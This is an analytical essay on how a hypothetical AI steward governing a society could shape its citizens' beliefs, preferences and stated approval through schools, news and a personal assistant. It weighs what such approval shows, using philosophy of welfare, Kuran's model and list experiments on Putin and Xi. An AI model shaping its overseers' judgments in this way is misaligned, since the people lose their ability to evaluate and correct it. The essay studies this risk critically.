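# Judging an AI steward that shapes its judges' approval and wellbeing

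## What it means for a ruler to shape the people who judge it

An AI steward is an AI system with lasting authority over a society's major decisions, such as setting the budget and choosing which hospitals to build. No country has one. If one did, asking the people living under the steward would be an obvious way to find out whether it ruled well, but a system able to run a country could probably also affect what its people believe, want and expect, and so how they answer. Political philosophers have long had the same worry about human rulers.

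Suppose a steward has governed for twenty years, and a poll finds that 90 per cent of adults approve of it. The steward also writes the school curriculum, edits the main news service and runs the personal assistant that nearly everyone consults about jobs, illnesses and family quarrels. Most respondents under thirty learned from the steward what a government is for. All the respondents heard about last year's floods from it, and some asked the assistant whether the survey was worth answering.

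Parts of this arrangement already exist, but different organizations run them and the AI has no authority to govern. OpenAI (2026) announced a partnership with Malta's government in May to give all Maltese citizens its ChatGPT Plus chatbot and a course in AI literacy. South Korea has a larger plan. Stan (2026) reported in *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access* that Seoul had opened bidding for a free chatbot and public-service agent, to run through 2030. The government named three consortia in August and scheduled a beta test for September, according to TechSpot's *South Korea is giving its entire population free access to AI* (2026). xAI (2025), Elon Musk's AI company, said it would put its Grok chatbot into more than 5,000 public schools in El Salvador within two years and reach over a million students.

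El Salvador is also useful because its president, Nayib Bukele, has the kind of approval the imaginary steward has. In September 2026 the pollster CID Gallup interviewed 1,208 adults face to face, and 92 per cent approved of him, as Canal 12's *Costo de la vida continúa preocupando a los salvadoreños* (2026) reported. The same poll contains all three kinds of verdict that matter for a steward, a verdict being any human judgment offered for or against it. The 92 per cent approval is an endorsement. The 62 per cent who say their household is better off than a year ago are giving something closer to a satisfaction report. The share of households reporting a robbery or assault over four months, one in twenty, is the sort of figure that goes into a score on a measure of flourishing, along with life expectancy and literacy. The three need not rise and fall together. Nearly half of the respondents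 named covering basic needs as their main worry, so many people endorse the president while worrying about affording essentials.

### Five routes from ruler to verdict

Influence is any effect the steward has on the beliefs, wants, expectations or expression of the people who judge it. The definition is deliberately broad and does not imply wrongdoing, since a steward that publishes honest accounts also influences people.

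The simplest way for a steward to shape its judges is to choose what they learn. A history syllabus could give six weeks to the famine before the steward took office and one line to the rail disaster in its sixth year, without containing a false sentence. Pupils who grew up on it would compare the present with the famine, and the present would look good. A parent could spot the imbalance in a textbook, because every pupil gets the same text. The tutoring that xAI promises for El Salvador would adjust to each student's pace, preferences and mastery. A steward with a tutor like that could vary the emphasis for each child, which would be much harder to notice.

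A steward can also change what people want, even without planning to. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, describe a loop in recommender systems, the software that picks the next song or video. The software learns a user's tastes from behaviour, its suggestions change the behaviour, and the new behaviour produces new tastes. If the steward's assistant suggested quiet evenings at home because people tend to accept that suggestion, fewer of them could want to go to public meetings ten years later. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, a 2023 proposal to widen the Act, pointed out that the Act then covered only distorted behaviour, while a preference distorted at one time may change behaviour harmfully much later. For example, someone could acquire a taste at school and act on it in a referendum at forty.

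In what *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) calls the reflexivity problem, people judge a cultural change with preferences that the change has already altered, so they may never feel that they have lost anything. The argument is conceptual and concerns AI's effect on culture in general rather than a single ruler, but a steward that runs the schools looks like the extreme case of this problem.

The steward can also narrow people's options until their expectations fall. Suppose it assigns everyone a town to live in. In the first year people are furious. After thirty years hardly anyone has met a person who chose their own town, the complaints have stopped, and reported satisfaction with housing has risen although no house has improved. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference, one that has adjusted to restricted options so that people stop wanting what they cannot have. Predictions can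 also restrict the options people consider. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports that AI predictions can influence behaviour without coercion, recommendations or changes in incentives, and that people may experience the resulting decisions as their own. For example, a girl may stop thinking about surgery after an assistant tells her she has a 4 per cent chance of becoming a surgeon, even though it has not forbidden her from trying.

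Making dissent risky to voice changes what people say, but may not change what they believe. If the civil service promotes people who sound cheerful in their conversations with the assistant, civil servants will learn to sound cheerful. Stating a preference in public that differs from the one held in private is called preference falsification. In El Salvador, Iudop, the polling institute of the Central American University (UCA), asked in 2025 how likely it was that someone would suffer for criticising the government or the president on social media or elsewhere. According to El Salvador Now's *Half of the population believes in possible reprisals for political opinions* (2025), 37 per cent thought it very likely and 20.9 per cent somewhat likely. Respondents in the same survey gave the president 8.15 out of 10, according to UCA's *Evaluation survey of Nayib Bukele´s sixth year in office*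 (2025).

The first finding should not be subtracted from the second, because Iudop asked about criticism in public, which is different from answering an interviewer, and 39 per cent thought reprisals unlikely or not at all likely. Better security also gives Salvadorans a reason to approve that is unrelated to fear of reprisals. Infobae's *El presidente Nayib Bukele alcanza récord de aprobación* (2026) reports a January telephone poll by LPG Datos in which 91.9 per cent approved and 70.3 per cent named better security as the main achievement. LPG Datos belongs to a newspaper that Bukele calls the opposition's most important. But the government's main tool against the gangs is a state of exception that suspends constitutional guarantees. EFE's *Los salvadoreños califican al presidente Bukele con una nota de 8,24* (2026) reports more than 92,480 detentions and more than 530 deaths in state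 custody under it. The 92 per cent approval could reflect both gratitude and caution, and the figure alone cannot distinguish them.

The last route is to redefine the measure. A wellbeing index that scores health at 0.9 and political voice at 0.3 stands at 0.60 if the two are weighted equally. Giving health nine-tenths of the weight raises the index to 0.84 without changing anyone's life. Any composite index has this weakness. Sahoo proposes one to track how far culture remains in human hands, a weighted sum of four parts, and would have citizens' assemblies help set the weights. That is sensible, but under a steward the assembly members would have been educated in the steward's schools, which could influence the weights they choose.

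### What a verdict is for

How much any of this weakens the 90 per cent figure depends on which of three different purposes the figure is meant to serve.

People's approval of their ruler might be evidence of good rule, which itself consists in something else, such as fair courts or fewer early deaths. Approval might also be part of what makes the rule good. If governing well means, at least partly, that people are happy, then their happiness counts even if it isn't a sign of anything further. Or approval might authorise the ruler to govern, as a patient's signature on a consent form gives a surgeon the right to operate even if the operation turns out to be a poor idea.

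The people who no longer mind which town they live in may be truly happy, but their contentment is weak evidence that the steward assigns towns well, because they would have got used to bad assignments too. It is also doubtful as consent, since they never had an alternative. The cheerful civil servants' approval is worse in all three respects because it comes from fear. It is poor evidence, needn't involve any happiness, and gives the steward no authority.

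*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that an AI system that manufactures consensus through persuasion may get agreement without the civic learning that makes agreement valuable and creates the conditions for it to be binding. The paper discusses AI in public debate, but the point also applies to an AI that rules. On this view, the force of people's consent depends partly on how they came to give it.

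Much of the disagreement about stewards comes from people having different roles for contentment in mind. Two people can both be right when one says that contentment counts however it arose, thinking of it as happiness, and the other replies that the steward's own schools produced it, thinking of it as evidence or consent.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a verdict measures how strongly it supports the claim that the steward rules well. It is the probability of getting that verdict if the steward rules well, divided by the probability of getting it if the steward rules badly. Multiplying the prior odds that the steward rules well by this ratio gives the odds after the verdict.

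If 90 per cent of citizens would approve of the steward under good rule and 30 per cent under bad rule, a randomly chosen citizen is three times as likely to approve under good rule. Someone who starts at odds of 1 to 1 that the steward rules well moves to 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent, on hearing that she approves. But if the steward uses the schools, the news and the assistant to raise approval under bad rule to 90 per cent as well, she is equally likely to approve either way. The same answer then leaves the odds at 1 to 1 and the probability at 50 per cent.

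| Approve if rule is good | Approve if rule is bad | Likelihood ratio | Probability of good rule after one yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 3 | 75% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 90% | 80% | 1.13 | 53% |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% |
| 90% | 95% | 0.95 | 49% |

The bottom row shows a steward that works harder on its image when it has something to hide, so approval counts very slightly against it. Complaints lose their value as evidence too. With the figures in the top row, 10 per cent of citizens would say no under good rule and 70 per cent under bad, so a no lowers the probability of good rule to 12.5 per cent. If 90 per cent would say yes under either kind of rule, a no leaves the probability at 50 per cent, the same as a yes.

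These calculations cover one citizen's answer. A second citizen's yes triples the odds again only if her answer is independent of the first, given how the steward actually rules. That is hard to assume when the steward talks to both citizens every day.

The rule is awkward to apply because the poll supplies only one of the two figures. Someone has to estimate the other, which is what people would have said if they had been ruled in the opposite way. El Salvador has some relevant evidence. According to Infobae, the same newspaper's series has earlier presidents at 72, 69.3 and 38.1 per cent at the same point in office, so Salvadorans have been willing to give a pollster a low number. It is less clear whether they still would, since those presidents governed before the state of exception. The comparison would be even more out of date for a steward that had been in power for twenty years and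 whose schools had educated every young adult.

Influence can also raise the ratio. Suppose that people know very little about their government, and 60 per cent would approve of it under good rule and 50 per cent under bad. The ratio is 1.2, so an observer who thought good and bad rule equally likely would, after hearing one person approve, put the probability of good rule at about 55 per cent. Then the steward starts publishing accurate hospital death rates, whatever they show, and approval becomes 90 per cent under good rule and 20 per cent under bad. The ratio rises to 4.5 and the probability to about 82 per cent. The test for any influence is therefore whether it would have pushed people the same way under bad rule. The death rates are independent evidence, meaning evidence that would have been different if the steward had ruled badly, whatever the steward wanted people to think.

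### Permissible change and manipulation

Consent needs a different test, because only some ways of changing a person's mind leave her consent fully her own. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or subverting a person's reasoning. Franklin and colleagues give the most useful account of which preference changes are acceptable, though they offer criteria and no formal definition. For them, a preference is any mental process, conscious or automatic, that makes someone like or dislike something. People also have meta-preferences, about which preferences to have (a man may wish he were free of a prejudice), and preference-change preferences, about how their preferences are formed. On the account they draw on, learning and deliberate work on one's own character are acceptable, since the person brings them about herself. Hidden influence and induced addiction are not. They object to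 hidden influence because the person cannot correctly understand why she now wants what she wants.

People disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that it does not. Someone can know exactly how an app keeps her scrolling and still keep scrolling. On that account, an outside party manipulates a person by deliberately changing her preference without her permission and leaving her less autonomous. If that is right, a steward could publish every technique it uses and still be manipulating people.

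Schooling fits neither category well, because it is learning that young children don't initiate. Permission is a worse problem. A preference about how one's preferences may change is itself a preference, so a steward in charge of the schools can shape it too. If the steward raises a generation to welcome its guidance, they will sincerely grant permission for more. Franklin and colleagues were writing mostly about recommender systems and nudges, whose users formed their ideas of fair influence elsewhere, whereas the steward's citizens may have formed theirs entirely under its influence.

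Whether an influence is permissible or manipulative also doesn't determine whether it raises or lowers the likelihood ratio. A steward might argue openly that patience with governments is a virtue, and citizens might examine its reasons and accept them. The steward hasn't manipulated anyone, yet approval under bad rule rises and the ratio falls. An assistant that exploits people's vanity to get them to read accurate death rates does manipulate them, but their approval becomes better evidence.

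## The view that contentment counts however it came about

Someone could agree that the steward's influence can ruin approval as evidence and as consent, and still say that a steward that makes people happy has done them good. Hedonists about welfare take this view because they hold that a person's life goes well for her to the extent that she finds it agreeable, whatever the source of that feeling. L. W. Sumner's *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure* (1992) sets out the version that Jeremy Bentham and the later utilitarians shared. Bentham wrote that pleasure is good in itself and that this is "alike true of every sort of pain, and of every sort of pleasure". He counted fulfilment and quiet satisfaction as pleasures too.

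After thirty years, the people the steward assigned to towns enjoy living there. Their evenings are pleasant and their friends are nearby. Telling them that none of this benefits them because the steward arranged it would be odd, much like telling a patient that her relief doesn't count because it came from a pill.

The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick defined pleasure as a feeling that the person having it regards as desirable. On his account, a steward can add pleasure without changing what anyone does. For example, its schools could teach pupils to like the quiet evenings that bored their parents, and the same evenings would become pleasant. The view doesn't require hedonism, because anyone who thinks happiness is one of several things that make a life go well can accept that the steward has given its citizens something of value.

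### Skinner and the unshaped judge

The obvious objection is that the steward itself produced these wants. The psychologist B. F. Skinner, who studied how rewards shape behaviour, thought this objection rested on a mistake about where wants come from. His novel *Walden Two* (1948) describes a community of about a thousand people whose founder has designed their upbringing. Small children are given lollipops dusted with sugar, so that any lick shows, and may eat them later only if they haven't licked them. They grow up to be patient adults who work about four hours a day and mostly do as they like, though unelected planners have shaped what they like.

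Skinner argued in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971) that genes and surroundings produce everything a person wants, and that parents, employers and advertisers are already part of those surroundings. People who refuse to design a culture, he argued, leave the shaping to accident or to whoever else is doing it. On this view, every judge has been shaped by something. A woman who grew up before the steward would judge it with wants that came from her parents and the television she watched.

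That is hard to dispute, but it doesn't make all sources of approval equal. A thermometer's reading has a cause too, and it is informative because that cause is the temperature. Skinner's argument shows that we can't reasonably demand a judge whom nothing has shaped, but we can still demand one whom the steward has not shaped, or has shaped only by ruling well or badly. Skinner wanted a check on the designers, and thought they should belong to the group they control so that they live with the results. An AI steward could not easily meet that condition, since it doesn't fall ill or send children to school.

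Much of the appeal of Skinner's argument comes from ordinary upbringing. A woman whose parents made her practise the violin every day may be grateful at forty, partly because the practice made her love music. Most people would count her gratitude in her parents' favour, even though her parents produced it. It seems unfair to refuse the same credit to a steward whose former pupils praise its schools.

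An adult's gratitude for childhood violin lessons is some evidence that the lessons were good, partly because children often resent their upbringing. Plenty of adults gave up the violin and still complain about the lessons. If the steward's schools produced grateful pupils whatever they taught, the pupils' gratitude would be much weaker evidence that the schooling was good.

### The experience machine

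Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains the best-known argument against the view. In it, a machine can give you any experience you like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back, and once inside you will not know you are in it. If only felt experience matters, you should plug in. In Nozick's 1989 version, you choose for the rest of your life, and everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside.

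Most people refuse to plug into the experience machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports refusal rates of 84 and 71 per cent in two studies. The usual explanation is that people want to do things and be loved by others, and that merely feeling as if this were happening is not enough. But about a third of those who refused in the first study gave reasons that the thought experiment rules out, such as the machine breaking down.

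Felipe De Brigard suspected that people were simply attached to the lives they had. Psychologists call an irrational preference for keeping things as they are status quo bias. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) describes experiments in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and could swap for free. Only about 10 per cent swapped, although about half should have received the item they liked less.

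De Brigard's 2010 study therefore reversed Nozick's choice. Undergraduates read that, because of a mix-up, a machine had produced their entire lives so far, and that they could disconnect or stay. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) reports that 24 students received each version of the story. The Chronicle of Higher Education gives the results.

| What students learned about their real life | Chose reality | Stayed in the machine |
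|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 46% |
| They are in a maximum-security prison | 13% | 87% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |

The Monaco version is the most telling, because leaving would have given students wealth as well as a real life, and half of them still chose to stay. In another version, where students learned that life outside was not at all like the life they knew, 59 per cent seem to have chosen to stay. If people refused Nozick's machine because they strongly preferred reality, far more students should have chosen to leave.

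But the study is small, and a result of 54 per cent from 24 students is compatible with anything from about 35 to 72 per cent among students in general. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, also points out that De Brigard did not put Nozick's original question to any of his groups. The comparison with 84 per cent is therefore between different people in different experiments.

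The philosopher Basil Smith objected in 2011 that leaving the machine also means losing everyone you know. Weijers later tested how much this matters. When he offered a machine to 140 Americans online, 42 per cent said they should accept. He told another 101 that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own, and 68 per cent of them said they should accept. So much of the apparent love of reality is probably love of particular people. De Brigard still holds that the refusals don't show that people value reality itself. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he also points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning and fulfilment.

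These experiments undercut a quick refutation of hedonism, but they also make citizens' loyalty to the steward weaker evidence in its favour. Nearly half the students in the plainest version would have stayed in a machine they had only just heard about. A citizen may likewise want to keep the steward mainly because she is used to it.

A steward's citizens would still live in the real world. If the steward made them cheerful about their circumstances, it would be more like the pill in Hindriks and Douven's 2018 study, which lifts a person's mood without changing her perception of the world. In that study, 53 per cent of participants would take the pill and 29 per cent would enter the experience machine. People are much more hostile when all of society is involved. In 2021, Inglis asked participants at a Chinese university about a world in which every sentient being is plugged into a machine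 that supplies constant pure pleasure, and only 5.3 per cent thought this would be a good future. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, some may have imagined it as boring or disgusting, in which case they were not imagining constant pleasure.

### Sumner's authentic happiness

In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), Sumner agrees with the hedonist that nothing makes a person better off unless it enters her experience. But he says that happiness amounts to welfare only when it is authentic, meaning informed and autonomous. In *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?* (2008), Petersen explains both conditions and argues against the first.

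Sumner includes the information condition because of cases like the deceived businessman, who dies believing that his family loved him and his firm was sound, when his wife was cheating on him and his partner was embezzling. The condition requires that people's happiness not rest on false beliefs about the parts of life that matter to them. They know enough when no further fact would change their assessment of their lives. If the businessman learned the truth and still said his life had been good, Sumner would accept his answer.

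This gives a usable test for a steward. Suppose people are content partly because they believe nobody could have predicted last year's floods, when in fact the steward ignored a warning. The test is to tell them about the warning and see whether they are still as content with their lives. If they are, their contentment didn't depend on the false belief.

Autonomy is harder to test. Sumner worries that indoctrination or exploitation may have lowered the standards by which people assess their lives, so that the assessment is not really theirs. Telling them the facts would not fix that, because pupils could know the steward's whole record and still have learned at school to expect very little. Sumner leaves open what autonomy consists in, and Skinner's argument poses a problem here, because something shaped every standard that anyone has. Sumner therefore needs a way to distinguish education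 from indoctrination. Franklin and colleagues' distinction between learning and hidden influence might provide one, though it is hard to apply to young children.

A hedonist can attack the information condition by looking at misery instead of happiness. In Petersen's example, a man points a toy gun at your head, counts to ten and walks away. You were terrified because you thought the gun was real. Since that belief was false, you don't qualify as badly off during the count under Sumner's theory, which is very hard to believe. If misery based on a false belief still makes your life worse, it is unclear why happiness based on one shouldn't make it better.

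Petersen also imagines that you must choose which of two dying patients to visit. One would be delighted because he wrongly thinks you like him. The other knows you don't like him and would enjoy the visit only a little. Sumner holds that only welfare matters morally, and on his theory the first patient's delight is not welfare. It should therefore count for nothing in your decision, which seems wrong.

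One solution is to say that happiness resting on deception or indoctrination still benefits a person, but less than authentic happiness would. Sumner would then have to stop treating his conditions as strictly necessary. Still, the most plausible view of the steward's contented citizens seems to be that they have gained something, but would have gained more if their contentment had been informed and their own.

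### Being glad afterwards

The violinist's gratitude raises a further problem, unrelated to deception. Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, asks when the prospect of being glad later is a good reason to do something. Often it is. If you will be glad tomorrow that you worked tonight instead of going to the cinema, you should probably work. But a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby should wait, even though she can predict that she will love the child and be glad she had it.

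Harman traces the mistake to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, you should have a preference now if you reasonably expect to hold it later, and to be reasonable in doing so, and expect to be no worse placed then to know the facts or evaluate them. The matching principle for beliefs is plausible because beliefs aim at the truth, which stays the same. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change, because we come to love different people. At thirty, the mother can admit that waiting would have been better and still reasonably prefer the life with her daughter, because she loves her. She doesn't have that reason at fourteen, before her daughter exists.

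Harman makes the same argument about parents who did not have their baby's deafness treated and who love the adult she became. Harman assumes that hearing would have been better for the child, an assumption many deaf advocates reject. This case resembles schooling more than the teenage mother's case does, because the child would have been the same person if treated, but with a different character.

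Harman sets aside cases of distorted gladness, such as a drug that makes people happy with choices that harm them. Her argument therefore applies even to a steward that has never misled anyone. Such a steward might send a man to a cold northern town at twenty, where he meets his wife. At sixty he doesn't wish that he had chosen his own town. His preference is reasonable, but it doesn't show that assigning towns is a good policy. He would probably also have been glad if he had chosen for himself and married someone else, and gladness that is equally likely either way has a likelihood ratio of 1. Harman thinks this symmetry is only part of the problem, because it tempts people to conclude that both options were fine when one may have been much worse.

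Of Harman's examples, the army is the closest to the steward's schools. Someone considering enlisting enjoys challenging authority, but expects that the army would make him respect it and that he would later value the change. Harman denies that this expected approval is a good reason to enlist. Likewise, the violinist can reasonably be glad that she became a musician even if her parents' method was worse than the alternatives.

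### Whether people are happy, and compared with what

Even if happiness produced by the steward is a benefit, a defender of the steward still has to show that people are happy, and whether their survey answers show this depends on how those answers came about. Hedonists care about how people feel, but surveys usually measure how people evaluate their lives. The Happier Lives Institute, which researches wellbeing, describes the most common measure as a question about how satisfied people are with their lives, on a scale from 0 to 10. A steward could persuade citizens that an ordinary life deserves a 7 instead of a 5, and their average score would rise by two points without anyone feeling better.

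*The Elements of Well-Being* observes that a person can feel satisfied with her life while deluded about nearly everything except whether she feels satisfied. This makes her the authority on her own feelings, but the number she gives a pollster may still be unreliable because she may choose it out of caution. Asking people how they felt at particular times would get closer to what hedonists care about, but frightened people could distort those answers too.

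Even if citizens are really happy, a hedonist cannot conclude that the steward has ruled well, because another policy might have produced more happiness. Suppose citizens average 8 out of 10 for happiness and die at sixty, because the steward spends little on medicine and has taught them to accept early death calmly. Under a different policy they would average 7.5 and live to eighty. If the scores can be added up over the years, a typical life contains 480 points under the steward's policy and 600 under the alternative, which is a quarter more, so the hedonist should prefer the alternative. The steward would still do better in a survey, because surveys reach only the living, who are happier under its policy.

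## The view that approval counts if people can state it privately

A survey can show how satisfied people are only if they answer honestly, and people living under a powerful steward may be afraid to. Some political scientists who study authoritarian governments treat this as a measurement problem and hold that approval of a powerful ruler is informative once people can safely give or withhold it.

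There is a good case for counting approval that people can state privately. People know a great deal about how their government treats them, such as whether the clinic has medicine and whether the police want bribes, and often know more than outside experts. Democracies rely on this knowledge when they hold secret ballots, and there is no obvious reason it would become worthless under an AI steward.

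Privacy can also greatly raise the likelihood ratio. If 90 per cent of citizens privately approve of the steward under good rule and 30 per cent under bad rule, one person's private yes has a ratio of 3. But if fear under bad rule leads another 50 per cent of citizens to say they approve, a yes in an open poll has a ratio of only 1.13.

### Kuran's two preferences

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) models how far public support can differ from private opinion. Each person in the model has two political preferences. Her private preference is the position she would take in a secret ballot, on a scale from 0 (keep the government) to 1 (replace it). Her public preference is the position she takes in front of other people.

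Two things affect what a person says in public. Each side rewards its supporters, and the rewards grow as the side gets bigger. She also dislikes misrepresenting her views, and dislikes it more the further her public position is from her private one. She ignores her effect on who governs, because one person's stance hardly changes it.

In a simple version of the model, let S be the share of people who openly oppose the government and x be a person's private preference for the opposition, from 0 to 1. Siding with the opposition is worth S + x to her, and siding with the government is worth (1 − S) + (1 − x). She therefore joins the opposition once S reaches her threshold, 1 − x. Someone whose x is 0.8 joins once a fifth of the population has.

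In a group of ten people whose private preferences for replacing the government run from 1.0 down to 0.1 in steps of 0.1, five would rather replace it, four would rather keep it and one is indifferent. If the government punishes dissent harshly enough to raise everyone's threshold for opposing it publicly by ten percentage points, even the keenest opponent waits for one other person to go first. Nobody does, so all ten support the government in public.

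Then the government stops punishing dissent, and the thresholds fall back. The strongest opponent now speaks out without waiting for others. That puts open opposition at 10 per cent, which is enough for the second person to join, and the second person's joining is enough for the third. This continues until even the government's strongest supporter, whose threshold is 90 per cent, has joined. Public support falls from 100 per cent to zero, although a secret ballot would have shown an almost even split throughout. The unanimity after the collapse is as misleading as the unanimity before it, and Kuran thinks this is partly why revolutionary governments are so suspicious of their own supporters.

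Kuran applied the idea to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991). East Europeans hid their dislike of communist rule and so misled everyone, including one another, about the chances of a successful uprising. Their governments looked invincible, but open opposition could grow very fast once enough people lost their fear, as it did in 1989. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) mentions one account in which small protests in Leipzig showed East Germans that others shared their dislike of the regime and would act on it.

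Iran also fits the model well. In September 1977 a CIA study concluded that the Shah's position was very secure, but he left the country sixteen months later. In between, he gave the press more freedom and hesitated to use force against the crowds, which in Kuran's terms lowered people's thresholds. Kuran told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in an interview that such events would surprise nobody if people's preferences were visible.

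None of this implies that a ruler with near-unanimous support is secretly hated, since a popular ruler would get the same public support. Feigned support may also be less common than Kuran's cases suggest. Shen and Truex found, in *In Search of Self-Censorship*, that people in many authoritarian countries decline to answer survey questions about their government no more often than people in democracies do, so the questions may not feel very dangerous. But refusing to answer could itself look disloyal, in which case frightened people would say they approve. Shen and Truex also found more self-censorship where nobody can compete in an election for the top job, which would probably be the situation under a steward.

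### How a list experiment works

Researchers usually can't hold a secret ballot on a dictator, but a list experiment gives people some of the same protection. Suppose a polling firm wants to know how many citizens support the steward. It randomly divides 2,000 people into two equal groups. The first group hears three harmless statements: "I prefer tea to coffee", "I consider myself a sports fan" and "I would like to live by the sea". Each person tells the interviewer how many she agrees with, but not which ones. The second group hears the same three statements plus "I support the steward", and also gives only a number.

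Because people are randomly assigned to hear the extra statement, the two groups should agree with the harmless ones about equally often. Any difference between their average answers should therefore come from support for the steward. The answers might look like this.

| Statements agreed with | People who heard three | People who heard four |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 57 |
| 1 | 400 | 245 |
| 2 | 350 | 381 |
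| 3 | 100 | 255 |
| 4 | – | 62 |
| Average | 1.40 | 2.02 |

The difference between the averages is 0.62, so the firm estimates that 62 per cent of people support the steward. If 90 per cent say they do when the interviewer asks directly, the 28-point gap is its estimate of preference falsification.

Most people in the second group give answers, such as "two", that don't reveal whether they support the steward. But the 57 people who answer "zero" reveal that they don't, so some of them may prefer to say "one". If all of them did, the estimate would rise to about 68 per cent. Researchers reduce this problem by choosing the harmless statements so that few people will accept all of them or reject all of them.

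The method assumes that people count the sensitive statement honestly and that its presence doesn't change how they count the others. Even if both assumptions hold, the estimate is imprecise, because the harmless statements add noise and only half the sample hears the sensitive one. In the example, the margin of error is about 8 points. Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment typically has 14 times the variance of a direct question, so it would need 28,000 people to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000.

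A direct question can therefore be the better choice even when some people lie. According to the *Errata* to the paper, with 1,000 respondents, a list is likely to be more accurate only if lying shifts the direct answer by more than 5.6 points.

A further problem arises if people lie in opposite directions. Some of the steward's citizens might hide their disapproval from the authorities while others, living among its critics, hide their approval from their neighbours. These lies could cancel out, and the firm would find no gap.

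### Putin and Castro

The best-known use of the method on a single ruler is a series of experiments on support for Vladimir Putin. In January 2015, about 1,600 Russians heard a list of three politicians, Vladimir Zhirinovsky, Gennady Zyuganov and Sergei Mironov, and half of them heard Putin's name as well. On average, respondents said they supported 1.11 politicians on the list without Putin and 1.92 on the list with him, which implies 81 per cent support for him. When interviewers asked about him directly, the figure was 86 per cent. A second experiment, which replaced the three politicians with dead Russian and Soviet leaders, gave 79 per cent. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017), in *Is Putin's popularity real?*, concluded that his ratings largely reflected what Russians thought.

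The same team repeated the experiments from late 2020 to mid-2022 and found much larger gaps. In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023), Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues report that list estimates of Putin's support were 9 to 23 points below the direct answers in 2020 and 2021. Some estimates were as low as 40 per cent. Russia had become more repressive in the meantime, so fear was an obvious explanation.

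But the team also ran placebo lists, in which the extra name was someone Russians could safely dislike, such as Fidel Castro or the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev. Estimated support for these men was lower with the lists too.

| Name added to the list | Direct question | List | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, January 2015 | 86% | 81% | 5 |
| Castro, 2015 | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| Castro, March 2021 | 56% | 34% | 22 |
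| Putin, June 2021 | 69% | 46% and 48% | 21 to 23 |
| Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 40% | 14 |

It is very unlikely that a fifth of Russians were pretending to admire Castro out of fear. The more plausible explanation is artificial deflation, a tendency to undercount that gets worse as the list gets longer. It would affect Putin's list too, and in June 2021 his gap was almost the same as Brezhnev's. Frye and colleagues therefore think Putin was probably about as popular as ordinary polls suggested, though they can't rule out some falsification. They also admit that deflation may vary between politicians, in which case these lists can't establish anyone's popularity.

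In March 2021, soon after the opposition leader Alexei Navalny was arrested, 22 per cent of Russians said they supported him when asked directly, and the list estimate was 23 per cent. If lists undercount support for him too, his real support was considerably higher than people would admit. So fear may have distorted Russian polls after all, but more in answers about Navalny than in answers about Putin.

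The lists may still be useful for measuring change. If deflation was about the same in 2021 and 2022, subtracting one year's estimate from the other's cancels it out. Putin's support rose by around 15 points between June 2021 and June 2022 on both the direct question and the lists, so the increase after the invasion of Ukraine was probably real.

### China

The gaps in China are at least as large. In June and November 2020, researchers at the University of Southern California surveyed about 2,000 people online each time, matching the sample to the census on age, gender, income and province. About 94 per cent said they supported Xi Jinping's leadership when asked directly, but the estimates from the lists were between 65 and 70 per cent. Between 85 and 89 per cent said directly that China's system of government was best for the country, compared with an estimate of just over half from the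 lists.

Other estimates vary. Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, ran four list experiments online and found gaps of 16 to 22 points. Their 2019 published version has a gap of 25 points for confidence in the central government, according to Nicholson and Huang's *Making the List*. Nicholson and Huang's own experiments on trust in government found smaller gaps of 5 to 14 points. One set of lists in a face-to-face survey showed no falsification, but interviewers in such surveys have seen people count the statements on their fingers, which can reveal the ones they agree with.

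The Russian results suggest that the Chinese gaps may be artificial too. A deflation of 22 points, as with Brezhnev, would explain most of the gap for Xi. But one Chinese result went the other way. When asked directly, only 8 per cent of those who would not join a protest gave fear as the reason, while in the lists nearly 40 per cent of all respondents agreed that fear would keep them from protesting. Undercounting in the lists would have lowered the second figure, so it cannot explain why that figure is higher.

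Careless answers could explain both kinds of result, because people who pick numbers at random pull every estimate towards 50 per cent. But more than half of the respondents would have had to answer at random for this alone to lower Xi's support from 94 to 70 per cent. The researchers left out the fastest and slowest tenth of respondents, and excluding people who seemed inattentive made little difference. Fear therefore probably accounts for some of the Chinese gap, but it is hard to say how much without placebo lists like the Russian ones.

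Fear also seems to have changed which groups looked most loyal. When asked directly, ethnic minorities were more likely than the Han majority to say they supported Xi, but in the lists his support was about 20 points higher among the Han. The Chinese state represses minorities more, which gives them more to fear. A steward that compared regions by open approval could wrongly conclude that it was ruling best where people feared it most.

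Across 21 studies of support for authoritarian governments, Blair and colleagues find that people overstate their support by 14.2 points on average. They expect the true overstatement to fall between 4.5 and 23.9 points in about half of cases, so the average is a poor guide to any particular country. The calculation also attributes the whole gap to the sensitivity of the topic, so the true average is lower if artificial deflation is common.

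### Sincere approval and its causes

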